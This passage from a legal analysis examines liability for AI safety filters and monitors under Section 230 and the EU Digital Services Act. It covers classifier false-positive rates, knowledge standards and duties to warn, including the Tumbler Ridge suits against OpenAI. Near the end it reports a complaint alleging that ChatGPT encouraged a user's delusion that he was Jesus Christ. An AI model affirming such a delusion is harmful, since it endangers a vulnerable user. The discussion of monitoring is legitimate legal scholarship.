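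The trial judge dismissed the case. Fenwick's *Malwarebytes Obtains Section 230 Win*, a notice from the company's lawyers, reported that he had found no good-faith requirement in (B). In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal 2–1. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. The majority relied on the statute's policy aims, which include a competitive market and more user control. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She thought the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the law too broadly, and that judges have no authority to correct that.

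The majority otherwise read the catch-all phrase broadly. Enigma wanted to limit it to sexual or violent material, but the judges thought Congress had probably meant to include unwanted content that it could not identify in the 1990s, such as spam and malware.

The competition limit could be very important for guardrails, because cloud companies often sell filters and models together. If a cloud host's filter blocked answers from a rival's model more readily than answers from the host's own model, the rival could cite *Enigma*. The rival would not have to prove an anticompetitive motive at the start. The Ninth Circuit let Enigma's case proceed on its allegations, although Malwarebytes said it had flagged Enigma's products because they used deceptive tactics to frighten users.

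*This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, the trial judge dismissed it again, and the Ninth Circuit reversed him again. In June 2024 the judge refused another request to dismiss. He treated Malwarebytes's "threat" labels as possible advertising, partly because they appeared beside an "Upgrade Now" button. Goldman predicts that most security companies will never again flag a competitor, even when the warning would help customers. He offers no data, and he helped file a brief in the case for law professors who supported Malwarebytes. Still, seven years of litigation without a trial would make many vendors cautious.

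### The European counterpart

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a conduit, cache or host does not lose its liability exemption solely because it voluntarily looks for or removes illegal content, provided that it acts in good faith and diligently. Recital 26 explains that the company should act objectively and proportionately and provide safeguards against unjustified removal of lawful content. If it uses automated tools, it should take reasonable measures to ensure that they are reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible.

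A filter vendor would therefore need evidence of how often its software makes mistakes. Subparagraph (B) of the American law has no such condition, and subparagraph (A) requires good faith but does not mention accuracy.

Article 7 only preserves an exemption that a company already has, so a filter vendor that is not a conduit, cache or host gains nothing from it. Under Recital 26, courts are meant to disregard voluntary measures when they decide whether a service is neutral, so that a vendor's efforts do not count against it. Under the same recital, taking these measures does not necessarily qualify the company for an exemption.

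The part of Article 7 on voluntary measures also covers only illegal content, meaning information that breaks European or national law. AI filters block much that is lawful, including ordinary discussion of self-harm. The man's question about paracetamol was plainly legal. A second part of the article protects measures necessary to comply with the law, so a vendor that masks patients' names might argue that data-protection rules require it. That argument could help the vendor with the rule that a conduit or cache must not modify the information it handles, but the text doesn't settle whether it would.

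### Applying (c)(2) to an AI filter

No court appears to have applied (c)(2) to an independent AI filter, so the best available guides to how it would apply are the statute's wording and the two security software cases. Companies have had tactical reasons to avoid the wider question of how Section 230 applies to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a company sued over its model's statements may be able to win on other grounds, for example by arguing that nobody could reasonably take the output as fact. A company with such a defence has little reason to risk an unfavourable ruling on Section 230.

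A vendor that runs its classifier on its own servers has a good claim to be a covered service. Its customers' applications contact those servers with every question, which is a closer connection than Kaspersky's updates. If the pharmacy instead runs the vendor's classifier offline on its own machines, the vendor resembles the supplier of updates on CD and may be unprotected. The definition seems to require treating the same software differently in these two cases, although it is hard to see a policy reason for doing so.

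The blocked text must also be covered material. Unlike (c)(1), (c)(2) does not require that the material came from another information content provider. On a literal reading, a vendor could therefore rely on (c)(2) for blocking a model's answer without first establishing whose words the answer contains. Even a model provider that blocked its own model's answer might qualify.

*Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer's opinion article in the Daily Journal, takes the opposite view, that (c)(2) assumes a platform is moderating someone else's content. But the article is about people defamed by text that a chatbot released, so its argument is weaker against a company sued for withholding an answer. No court has decided whether (c)(2) covers a company that blocks its own model's answers.

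The blocker must also consider the material objectionable. After *Enigma*, a wrong dose could probably qualify if the vendor had chosen to screen for it. The toothache patient's case is harder, because the classifier mislabelled his message and nobody at the vendor thinks a request for help with an overdose is objectionable. He could argue that the vendor blocked his message by accident and never judged it objectionable. The vendor could reply that it considers the whole self-harm category objectionable, and that the protection would be nearly useless if it covered only correct blocks. The vendor seems to have the better argument, at least for honest mistakes, but neither security software case resolved the question.

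It is unclear whether a prompt filter restricts "access," and no court has ruled on the question. An output filter clearly does, because it stops an existing answer from reaching the patient. A prompt filter stops the patient's own words from reaching a model, before any answer exists, and the patient already has access to those words. Subparagraph (A) also covers restrictions on the "availability" of material, which fits prompt filters better, but (B) omits that word. A court could take a practical view and treat a prompt filter as restricting access to whatever the model would have written.

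A company that routes questions has less to gain from (c)(2). Its software may "pick" or "choose" content under the definition, but sending a question to a cheaper model does not restrict access to anything.

*Hardin v. PDX, Inc* (2014), an older pharmacy case from the California Court of Appeal, shows another limit. Kathleen Hardin went blind and suffered severe scarring after taking lamotrigine, a drug that can cause a dangerous skin reaction. According to the court, the leaflet she received from Safeway, a supermarket chain with pharmacies, omitted the most serious warning. The software company PDX supplied the system that printed the leaflets. It had changed the system to print only the full eight-section version, but Safeway wanted to keep a five-section one. PDX restored that option after Safeway agreed to cover PDX's liability.

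PDX argued that it only passed on a publisher's text, but the court rejected its Section 230 defence and allowed Hardin's case to continue. According to internetcases' *Section 230*, the court reasoned that PDX had taken part in creating or modifying the content by changing its software. Hardin needed to show only minimal merit at that stage, so the decision did not establish that PDX was liable. Still, a vendor that trims cautions from AI answers because a customer wants them shorter could face a similar claim. Subsection (c)(2) would be an awkward defence for that vendor, since wanting a shorter answer is different from finding the caution objectionable.

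The vendor and the pharmacy may also need to rely on different halves of (c)(2). The pharmacy decides which categories to block, so it would rely on (A), which would require it to show that it acted voluntarily and in good faith. If a statute obliged it to run the filter, a claimant could argue that the blocking was not voluntary. The vendor would prefer (B), which has neither requirement. A claimant might respond that a vendor whose own servers stop a message is doing the blocking and must satisfy (A). *Zango* favours the vendor, because the court applied (B) even though Kaspersky made the classifications.

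The patient is less like Kaspersky's customers, who chose the software and could remove it. The patient did not choose the pharmacy's filter, may not know it exists, and cannot switch it off. Subparagraph (B) covers tools supplied to "information content providers or others", so the person whose access is restricted need not be the buyer. But the Ninth Circuit defended the immunity partly because dissatisfied users could go elsewhere, and Fisher's worry about hidden blocking applies directly to the patient. The security software cases also concerned lost business, not physical injury, although the statute contains no exception for injury.

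### When harm gets through

Subsection (c)(2) may be a defense against a claim by the man whose question the filter blocked, but it is not a direct defense against a claim by the woman who received the wrong methotrexate dose, because she complains that the filter failed to restrict anything.

The Seventh Circuit centred its reading of the statute on this difference in *Doe v. GTE Corporation* (2003). Someone had used hidden cameras to film college athletes in changing rooms and sold the recordings through websites that GTE hosted, and the athletes sued GTE. Judge Frank Easterbrook described (c)(2) as a "safety net" that protects a host from the customer whose material it removes. He questioned why a law meant to free hosts from liability to the makers of offensive material should defeat claims by the victims. The athletes still lost, because they could not identify any state law that required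 a web host to protect them.

One can reasonably argue that (c)(2) should also cover failures to block. Subparagraph (B) protects "any action" taken to supply the technical means of blocking, and it doesn't require those means to work perfectly. On this view, a patient who sues a vendor over an inadequate filter is suing it for supplying a filter, which subparagraph (B) protects.

The history supports the argument, because Prodigy's liability arose from posts it had failed to remove. A vendor is in much the same position if selling a filter exposes it to claims it would have avoided by selling nothing. In *Enigma*, the Ninth Circuit even said that the protection for blocking overruled the Prodigy decision.

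The reply starts from the text of subparagraph (B), which concerns the means to restrict access to material that the provider or user considers objectionable. The pharmacy's vendor had no category for wrong doses, and its software treated the sentence about daily tablets as acceptable, so it is hard to argue that the vendor had supplied a means of restricting access to that sentence.

The historical argument is also weaker than it first appears. In *Zango*, the Ninth Circuit said that (c)(1) directly addresses the Prodigy problem and that (B) has a different aim. Congress used (c)(1) to protect services that miss harmful posts, by preventing courts from treating them as publishers of other people's words. Extending (B) to every failed filter could also protect a vendor that had never tested its product. Because (B) does not require good faith, even a vendor that knew its filter did not work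 could try to claim the immunity.

The reply is more convincing for the methotrexate patient. The question is closer if a self-harm filter releases an answer that encourages suicide, because the vendor considers that material objectionable and supplied a tool meant to block it. A court would have to decide whether a claim about the tool's failure would hold the vendor liable "on account of" supplying the tool. The security software cases do not settle this, because both involved companies whose products had been blocked.

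An outside vendor may still have (c)(1) as a defence when it is sued over content its filter failed to block, but a model provider that runs its own filter may not. If (c)(2) protects the provider when it blocks content, but neither provision protects it when it fails to block content, the provider has a legal reason to choose the stricter setting.

European law protects companies in almost the opposite way. Article 7 can help an exempt company keep its protection for illegal material its filter missed, but it gives no defence against a claim by someone harmed by a wrongful block, such as the man with paracetamol poisoning. He would still have to prove that the vendor was careless and that he would have reached hospital in time with a better filter.

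## What a monitor is taken to know

A monitor can produce evidence against the company that runs it. Suppose a gateway's monitor flags the fraudster whose letters cheat pensioners, but nobody acts on the flag and he keeps writing. If the pensioners sue the company for helping him, much will depend on the knowledge standard, the rule on how much a company must have known to be liable for someone else's wrong.

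### Grades of knowledge

A company has actual knowledge of a fact if it is aware of it. The gateway has actual knowledge of the fraud once an employee reads the letters and recognises it. Constructive knowledge covers facts that a company did not know but that a reasonable company in its place would have found out. A court might attribute constructive knowledge of the fraud to a gateway that left hundreds of pensioners' complaints unopened.

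A company has red-flag knowledge when it is aware of facts that make the wrong obvious, whether or not it drew the conclusion. An employee who saw the letters and a list of elderly recipients would have this knowledge even if she never thought of fraud. She had seen the facts, unlike the gateway that left the complaints unopened.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, as Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court said that recklessness, which it described as merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, was not enough.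 A company that runs a gateway is probably wilfully blind if it deletes an investigator's report unread because it expects bad news, but probably careless at most if it never bought a monitor.

Knowledge can also be general or specific. Every operator of a large gateway knows in general that some of its customers commit fraud, but it has specific knowledge only when it knows about a particular account or text.

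The level of knowledge that a claimant must prove varies by area of law. In patent law, a company is liable for inducing an infringement only if it knew of the infringement or was wilfully blind to it. In trademark law, a supplier can be liable if it keeps serving someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing, which Ochoa thinks sounds like a negligence standard. An ignored flag could therefore be enough evidence in a trademark case but not in a patent case.

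### How a notice creates knowledge

American copyright law has a formal procedure for notifying websites of infringement. To keep the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts users' uploads must promptly remove material after a proper notice. Even without a notice, it must quickly remove an upload if it knows that the upload is infringing (actual knowledge) or is aware of facts that make this apparent (red-flag knowledge). It does not have to search for infringements, and courts have held that both kinds of knowledge must concern specific material.

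A site with a million videos can truthfully say it did not know that one of them copies somebody's film, until it receives a notice identifying the video and the film. Under this procedure, called notice-and-takedown, the copyright owner searches for copies and the host removes them. A notice is only an accusation, however, and some are mistaken.

The EU applies a similar procedure to illegal content of every kind. In claims for damages, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act treats a host's awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent as equivalent to actual knowledge. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices electronically. A notice gives the host knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about an obvious threat would usually pass that test, while one about a disputed libel might not. Verfassungsblog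 (2025) describes a host that fails to act after a notice as liable for the content, though strictly the host only loses its exemption from liability.

The procedure suits AI conversations less well than websites. By the time anyone complains about an answer, the user has usually read it, and there may be nothing left to take down. Internet access providers have the same difficulty, which is why, Ochoa notes, the American statute does not require takedowns from them. A notice can still warn a gateway about something that will recur, such as a fraudster's account or a question about methotrexate that keeps producing the wrong dose.

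### Cox v. Sony

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) centred on repeated warnings about particular accounts. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file-sharing and traces it to an internet connection. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years.

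Cox responded to notices with warnings, then suspensions, and a subscriber faced termination after 13 notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony pointed to employees' statements that they were unwilling to act on notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox said its system had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices.

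A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. It reasoned that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough to make the supplier liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the appeals court accepted that the notices gave Cox constructive knowledge of particular users' repeat infringements.

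On 25 March 2026 all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider either induced infringement or tailored the service to it. A provider induces infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself benefited from that test in 1984, because people could lawfully use its Betamax video recorder to record a programme and watch it later.

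Cox was not liable for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it, because it had neither encouraged piracy nor designed its service for it. Sony argued that this left no purpose for the statutory safe harbour, which Congress had offered to providers that terminate repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the safe harbour creates defences and does not impose liability.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-route limit. She objected that a provider could now safely serve a customer who admits that a rival cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help the wrong succeed. In her view, a court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with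 it, may have intentionally aided the shooting even without wanting it.

Cox's knowledge was not specific enough for that inference. A notice identified the connection used to copy music, but not the household member, or neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, who had copied it. Cox knew even less about who was responsible when it sold access to regional providers with thousands of customers of their own. Sotomayor compared these providers to the middlemen in a 2025 case that Mexico brought against American gun makers. The gun makers knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

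A guardrail company can be on either side of Sotomayor's line. A gateway company that sees only the pharmacy's account is like Cox serving a regional provider, because it cannot tell one patient from another. A monitoring company that reads the conversations on one person's account knows far more than Cox did. In copyright cases, the majority's rule makes this difference irrelevant, and the gateway company's marketing matters more. An advertisement promising pictures of any cartoon hero with no copyright checks would be good evidence of inducement. The lack of a filter would not be enough by itself, although the court in *Grokster* counted it alongside other evidence of intent.

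Even within copyright, *Cox* does not cover direct infringement or vicarious liability. A company is vicariously liable if it can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, whether or not it knows about it. Cox escaped vicarious liability in the Fourth Circuit because it charged a flat monthly fee. That argument is weaker for a gateway that charges for each request. Courts are still working out how far *Cox* protects AI companies. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, has cited the decision in trying to narrow a lawsuit by film studios. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement.

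### Helping a wrong and being careless

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose under a statute that, unlike the Copyright Act, expressly makes helpers liable. In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had not done enough to remove the group.

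The court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the family had alleged the companies knew they played some part in ISIS's activities. But the statute required knowing and substantial assistance with the attack itself, and the family mostly described a failure to act. The complaint did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, and the companies gave ISIS no special treatment. The court worried that a different result would make any communications provider liable merely for knowing about wrongdoers and failing to stop them.

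*Taamneh* leaves more room for evidence of knowledge than *Cox* does. The court considered knowledge and assistance together, so strong proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other. An AI company could be more exposed than Twitter was. If its staff read a user's plan for an attack and its model keeps helping with it, the company has specific knowledge of the plan and is providing help tailored to it. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* reports that Jackson wrote separately to call the decision "narrow in important respects".

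Neither case settles a negligence claim. The justices in *Cox* were interpreting a copyright statute that does not mention secondary liability, and they were unwilling to extend that liability beyond their own precedents. In negligence, what the company should have known can be enough, and the claimant does not have to prove that the company intended harm. *Cox* and *Taamneh* are largely irrelevant to the methotrexate patient's claim, because she alleges that the vendor sold an inadequate filter, not that it helped a wrongdoer.

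Duty is usually the main obstacle in a negligence claim, because American law does not generally require a company to protect strangers from its customers. In *Taamneh*, the court suggested that the family's claims "might have more purchase" if the platforms had an independent duty in tort to remove the content. *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, quotes that passage and argues that the court was wrong to treat the platforms' conduct as mere inaction. Lawyers will test the question of duty in the case over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account before the shooting.

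What a company knows still matters much more to its liability under European law than it now does under American copyright law. A host that ignored thousands of precise notices would lose its exemption for the items they named. Cox might have fared better than such a host, because an access provider is a conduit and the conduit exemption does not depend on knowledge. A gateway that stores conversations for its monitor to examine may have difficulty qualifying as a conduit for the stored copies. The hosting exemption is also doubtful, because it requires that the copies be stored at the user's request.

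In criminal law, liability can depend on an individual's state of mind. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how German law would treat the people responsible for a model that a user exploits to make child sexual abuse images. A company cannot commit a crime under German law, but its legal representative can be liable for assisting one. Assistance must be intentional, and negligence is punishable only where a statute says so. Intent includes foreseeing a crime as possible and accepting it, which requires less than the certainty in Sotomayor's gun example. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think the quality of a provider's content moderation is one factor that may affect the result. They base their conclusions on interpreting statutes and hypothetical scenarios, not on convictions.

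### Is a flag knowledge?

None of these decisions concerned a classifier, software that scores a text for signs of danger. MarkMonitor's notices are the nearest comparison, but they came from outside the company, and in them MarkMonitor alleged specific infringements on specific connections. A classifier's score is the company's own estimate, and most of the texts it flags may be harmless.

A hypothetical monitor examines 10 million conversations, of which 100 contain real threats. It detects 95 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations, which would make it a good classifier.

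| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All conversations | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, because harmless conversations are so much more common than threatening ones that even a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms. A flag raises the chance that a conversation contains a threat from one in 100,000 to about one in 106, but a company that has only the flag still does not know that the user is dangerous.

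A jury can misread a monitor's score. A score of 0.97 out of 1 means a 97 percent chance of a real threat only if the vendor has calibrated the classifier against traffic in which threats are as rare as they are in practice. After a shooting, a lawyer could show jurors the score without mentioning that the monitor had also flagged 10,000 harmless conversations.

An unread flag is therefore weak evidence of actual knowledge. The better argument is that the company had constructive knowledge, because a reasonable company would have read the flag. At three minutes each, 10,100 flags take about 505 hours to review. If the 10 million conversations are a year's traffic, one employee could read every flag in about three months. If they are one day's traffic, the company would need more than 60 full-time reviewers, and a court might accept that it reads only the flags with the highest scores. Ignoring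 every flag would be harder to defend, especially for a vendor that advertises human review.

**A flag that staff have read** is much closer to actual knowledge. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the company cannot easily claim that it didn't know about a message its reviewer read. A violent message may still be fiction or a bad joke, but the dispute is then about whether the reviewer's judgment was reasonable. She may have had red-flag knowledge even if she decided that the user was harmless.

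**Repeated flags on one account** can be strong evidence that the user is dangerous. Suppose that every flagged user has a second conversation of the same kind. The monitor would flag about 90 of the 95 dangerous users again, but only about 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten users with two flags would be dangerous. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but often they are not, since a crime novelist may set off the monitor repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

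The amount of traffic on an account also matters. If the pharmacy's patients have 100,000 harmless conversations through one account, the monitor will flag about 100 of them. That account may have more flags than any other on the gateway only because it is busy. Sotomayor had the same reservation about notices concerning regional internet providers. If an account has one user, a second or third flag should probably prompt somebody to read the conversations, and a company that ignores it will struggle to say it had no reason to look.

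### The incentive not to look

If knowledge makes a company liable, it may be safer for the company to know less. Each flag a monitor produces is a document that a claimant can later obtain. A company could reduce that risk by sampling fewer conversations, deleting logs early or setting the threshold so high that the monitor rarely flags anything. A company that never installed a monitor would avoid its cost and produce no flags for a claimant to obtain.

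*Cox* weakens this incentive in copyright, because a provider that reads its notices is no more liable for contributory infringement than one that throws them away. But the ruling also removes a reason to act on the notices. Ochoa still expects websites that host files to honour takedown notices, since the safe harbour also protects them from direct and vicarious liability. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* also doubts that companies can safely ignore the notices.

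One answer to the incentive problem is that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. This works against a manager who tells staff to stop opening reports about a suspicious customer, but it works poorly against a company that never looked at anyone. *Global-Tech* requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company whose gateway handles 10 million conversations can be almost certain that some are criminal, but it has no reason to think that any particular one is. Justin Hughes, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a wilful blindness standard would survive in copyright after *Cox*.

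A duty to monitor would remove the advantage of ignorance more directly, since a company would be at fault for not looking. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act restricts this option. It prohibits any general obligation on conduits, caches and hosts to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The ban protects users' privacy and lawful speech as well as companies' budgets. Without it, a government could require a service to examine everyone's messages to find a few criminals.

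Article 8 does not prohibit voluntary monitoring, and a pharmacy can still require it by contract. It also does not rule out obligations in a specific case. A court could order a host to keep one identified libel from reappearing, but not to search all its traffic for libels. A filter vendor that is not a conduit, cache or host cannot rely on Article 8, just as it cannot rely on the exemptions.

Data-protection law may also require platforms to check content despite the ban on general monitoring. In *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Another post on Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the marketplace could be liable even though it had complied with the notice-and-takedown rules. The court held that an operator in the marketplace's position must identify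 advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. According to EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025), the judges said such duties under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, are not general monitoring.

*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) warns that the judgment may encourage platforms to remove far more lawful expression. Patients' questions about medicines are also sensitive data, but *Russmedia* concerned a public advertisement, which differs from a private answer to a patient. It is not yet clear how widely courts will apply the ruling.

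Lawmakers can also protect companies that choose to monitor, as Article 7 of the Digital Services Act does for covered services that search for illegal content. That protection covers only the search. The Act's recitals list a host's own investigations among the ways it can gain actual knowledge, so a host that finds a specific illegal item and leaves it in place loses its exemption from liability, just as it would if someone else had reported the item. A small vendor that cannot afford staff to review what a monitor flags may therefore be legally safer with no monitor than with one it ignores, unless a court decides that it had a duty to look.

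## When offering protection creates a duty to protect

Under the common law of the United States, Canada and England, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger or to stop one person from hurting another. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger's child drown commits no tort if she did nothing to put the child in danger. A court applying the common law would start from this rule when deciding whether a company should have looked at its traffic or acted on what it saw. Some continental European countries, such as Germany and France, are stricter and punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they safely could.

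Defenders of the rule say that forcing people to act restricts their liberty more than forbidding them to do harm. They also ask who should pay when any of a hundred bystanders could have helped. AI supply chains raise the same problem, because several companies may each have been able to prevent the same injury.

Two exceptions could apply to a guardrail company. Someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care, and some relationships require one party to protect outsiders from the other.

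### Taking on a protective task

American courts often take the rule on protective tasks from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. The section covers services that a company performs for one party to protect another. For example, a building's owner pays the lift inspector, but passengers can get hurt if she is careless.

The injured person must show that the defendant undertook to provide services to another, whether or not for payment, and should have recognised them as necessary to protect third parties. She must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that she suffered physical harm as a result. Finally, she must prove at least one of three conditions:

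- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- the defendant had undertaken to perform a duty that its customer owed to her;
- she was harmed because she or the customer relied on the service.

A lift inspector increases the risk if she damages the brake. If she agrees to carry out the safety checks that the owner owes the passengers, she takes on his duty. If the owner dismisses his own engineer because she is coming, he has relied on her. The section covers only physical harm, so pensioners who lose money to a fraudster would need another basis for their claim.

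Courts have rejected claims where the service was too remote from the injury. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who blamed silicone breast implants for their illnesses sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicones for its affiliate Dow Corning. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had no reason to see this research as necessary to protect implant patients. The seller of a general-purpose text classifier could make a similar argument, but a company that sells patient-safety monitoring to pharmacies would find that argument much harder to make.

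### The therapist's duty to warn

The leading case on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors alerted the campus police. The police found him rational and let him go after making him promise to avoid her, and he later killed her.

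The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty rests on the therapist's relationship with the patient. The police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with either her or Poddar.

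Lior counts 29 American states that now oblige therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to and four that have no such rule. Courts disagree about how clearly the therapist must be able to identify the victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county released him without warning the neighbours, and he killed a local boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not identified a particular victim.

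### Tumbler Ridge

Lawyers are now testing whether an AI company can have a similar duty. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

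The parties dispute what happened inside the company, as Bond (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. Complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. OpenAI has also said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report. Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. No court has made findings on these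 points.

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, filed a claim in British Columbia in March. On 29 April, families filed seven suits in federal court in California. The suits allege negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that brought them. Thirty more plaintiffs followed in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province of British Columbia has since filed its own suit.

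OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada because they involve British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). These subjects also bear on causation. Even if OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, the plaintiffs must show that the call would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. In *Tarasoff*, Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff even though the police had received a warning about him.

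In early December OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company denied having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". Days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had refused to seal all references to the shooter's conversations in the court papers, though the parties may still argue over the complete logs. As of the first week of December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

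OpenAI has a strong argument under existing California law. A therapist treats a patient personally, is trained to assess danger and can often seek to have the patient confined. OpenAI supplied software to a customer and then stopped, as far as it says it knew. *Tarasoff* also counts against basing a duty only on what OpenAI's staff had read, since the police in that case knew of a threat but owed no duty to warn. Neither Bond nor Edelson PC reports that Van Rootselaar named a target, so *Thompson* may also be an obstacle.

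The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI employed people to assess such threats and exercised control over the user when it banned her. If their allegations are true, those employees had already decided that the danger was serious enough to report. That makes their case easier than one in which a company ignored a classifier's score, but a court would still have to extend the law to a new relationship.

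The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the safeguards worked. They could also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals might have prompted a closer look. However, some of the refusals may not have concerned violence.

### Why one suit targets the chief executive

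Section 324A is hard to apply to a company that monitors its own product, because the section requires services "to another". *Lines v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court on 1 July 2026, shows one way to avoid this problem.

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and invited him to "come home" to God. Most of the claims are against both OpenAI and Altman, but the negligent undertaking claim is against Altman alone. The lawyers allege that OpenAI had assigned its safety teams to meet its duties to consumers, that Altman voluntarily took charge of this work to launch before a competitor, and that he cut months of testing to days. In this account, Altman performed a service for OpenAI, a separate legal person.

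In this claim, Lines pleads increased risk and the assumption of OpenAI's duty, but not reliance. Altman could respond that setting a launch date is an ordinary part of a chief executive's job. Lines has an advantage over the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because he was a user himself, so he does not need the court to recognise a duty to strangers.

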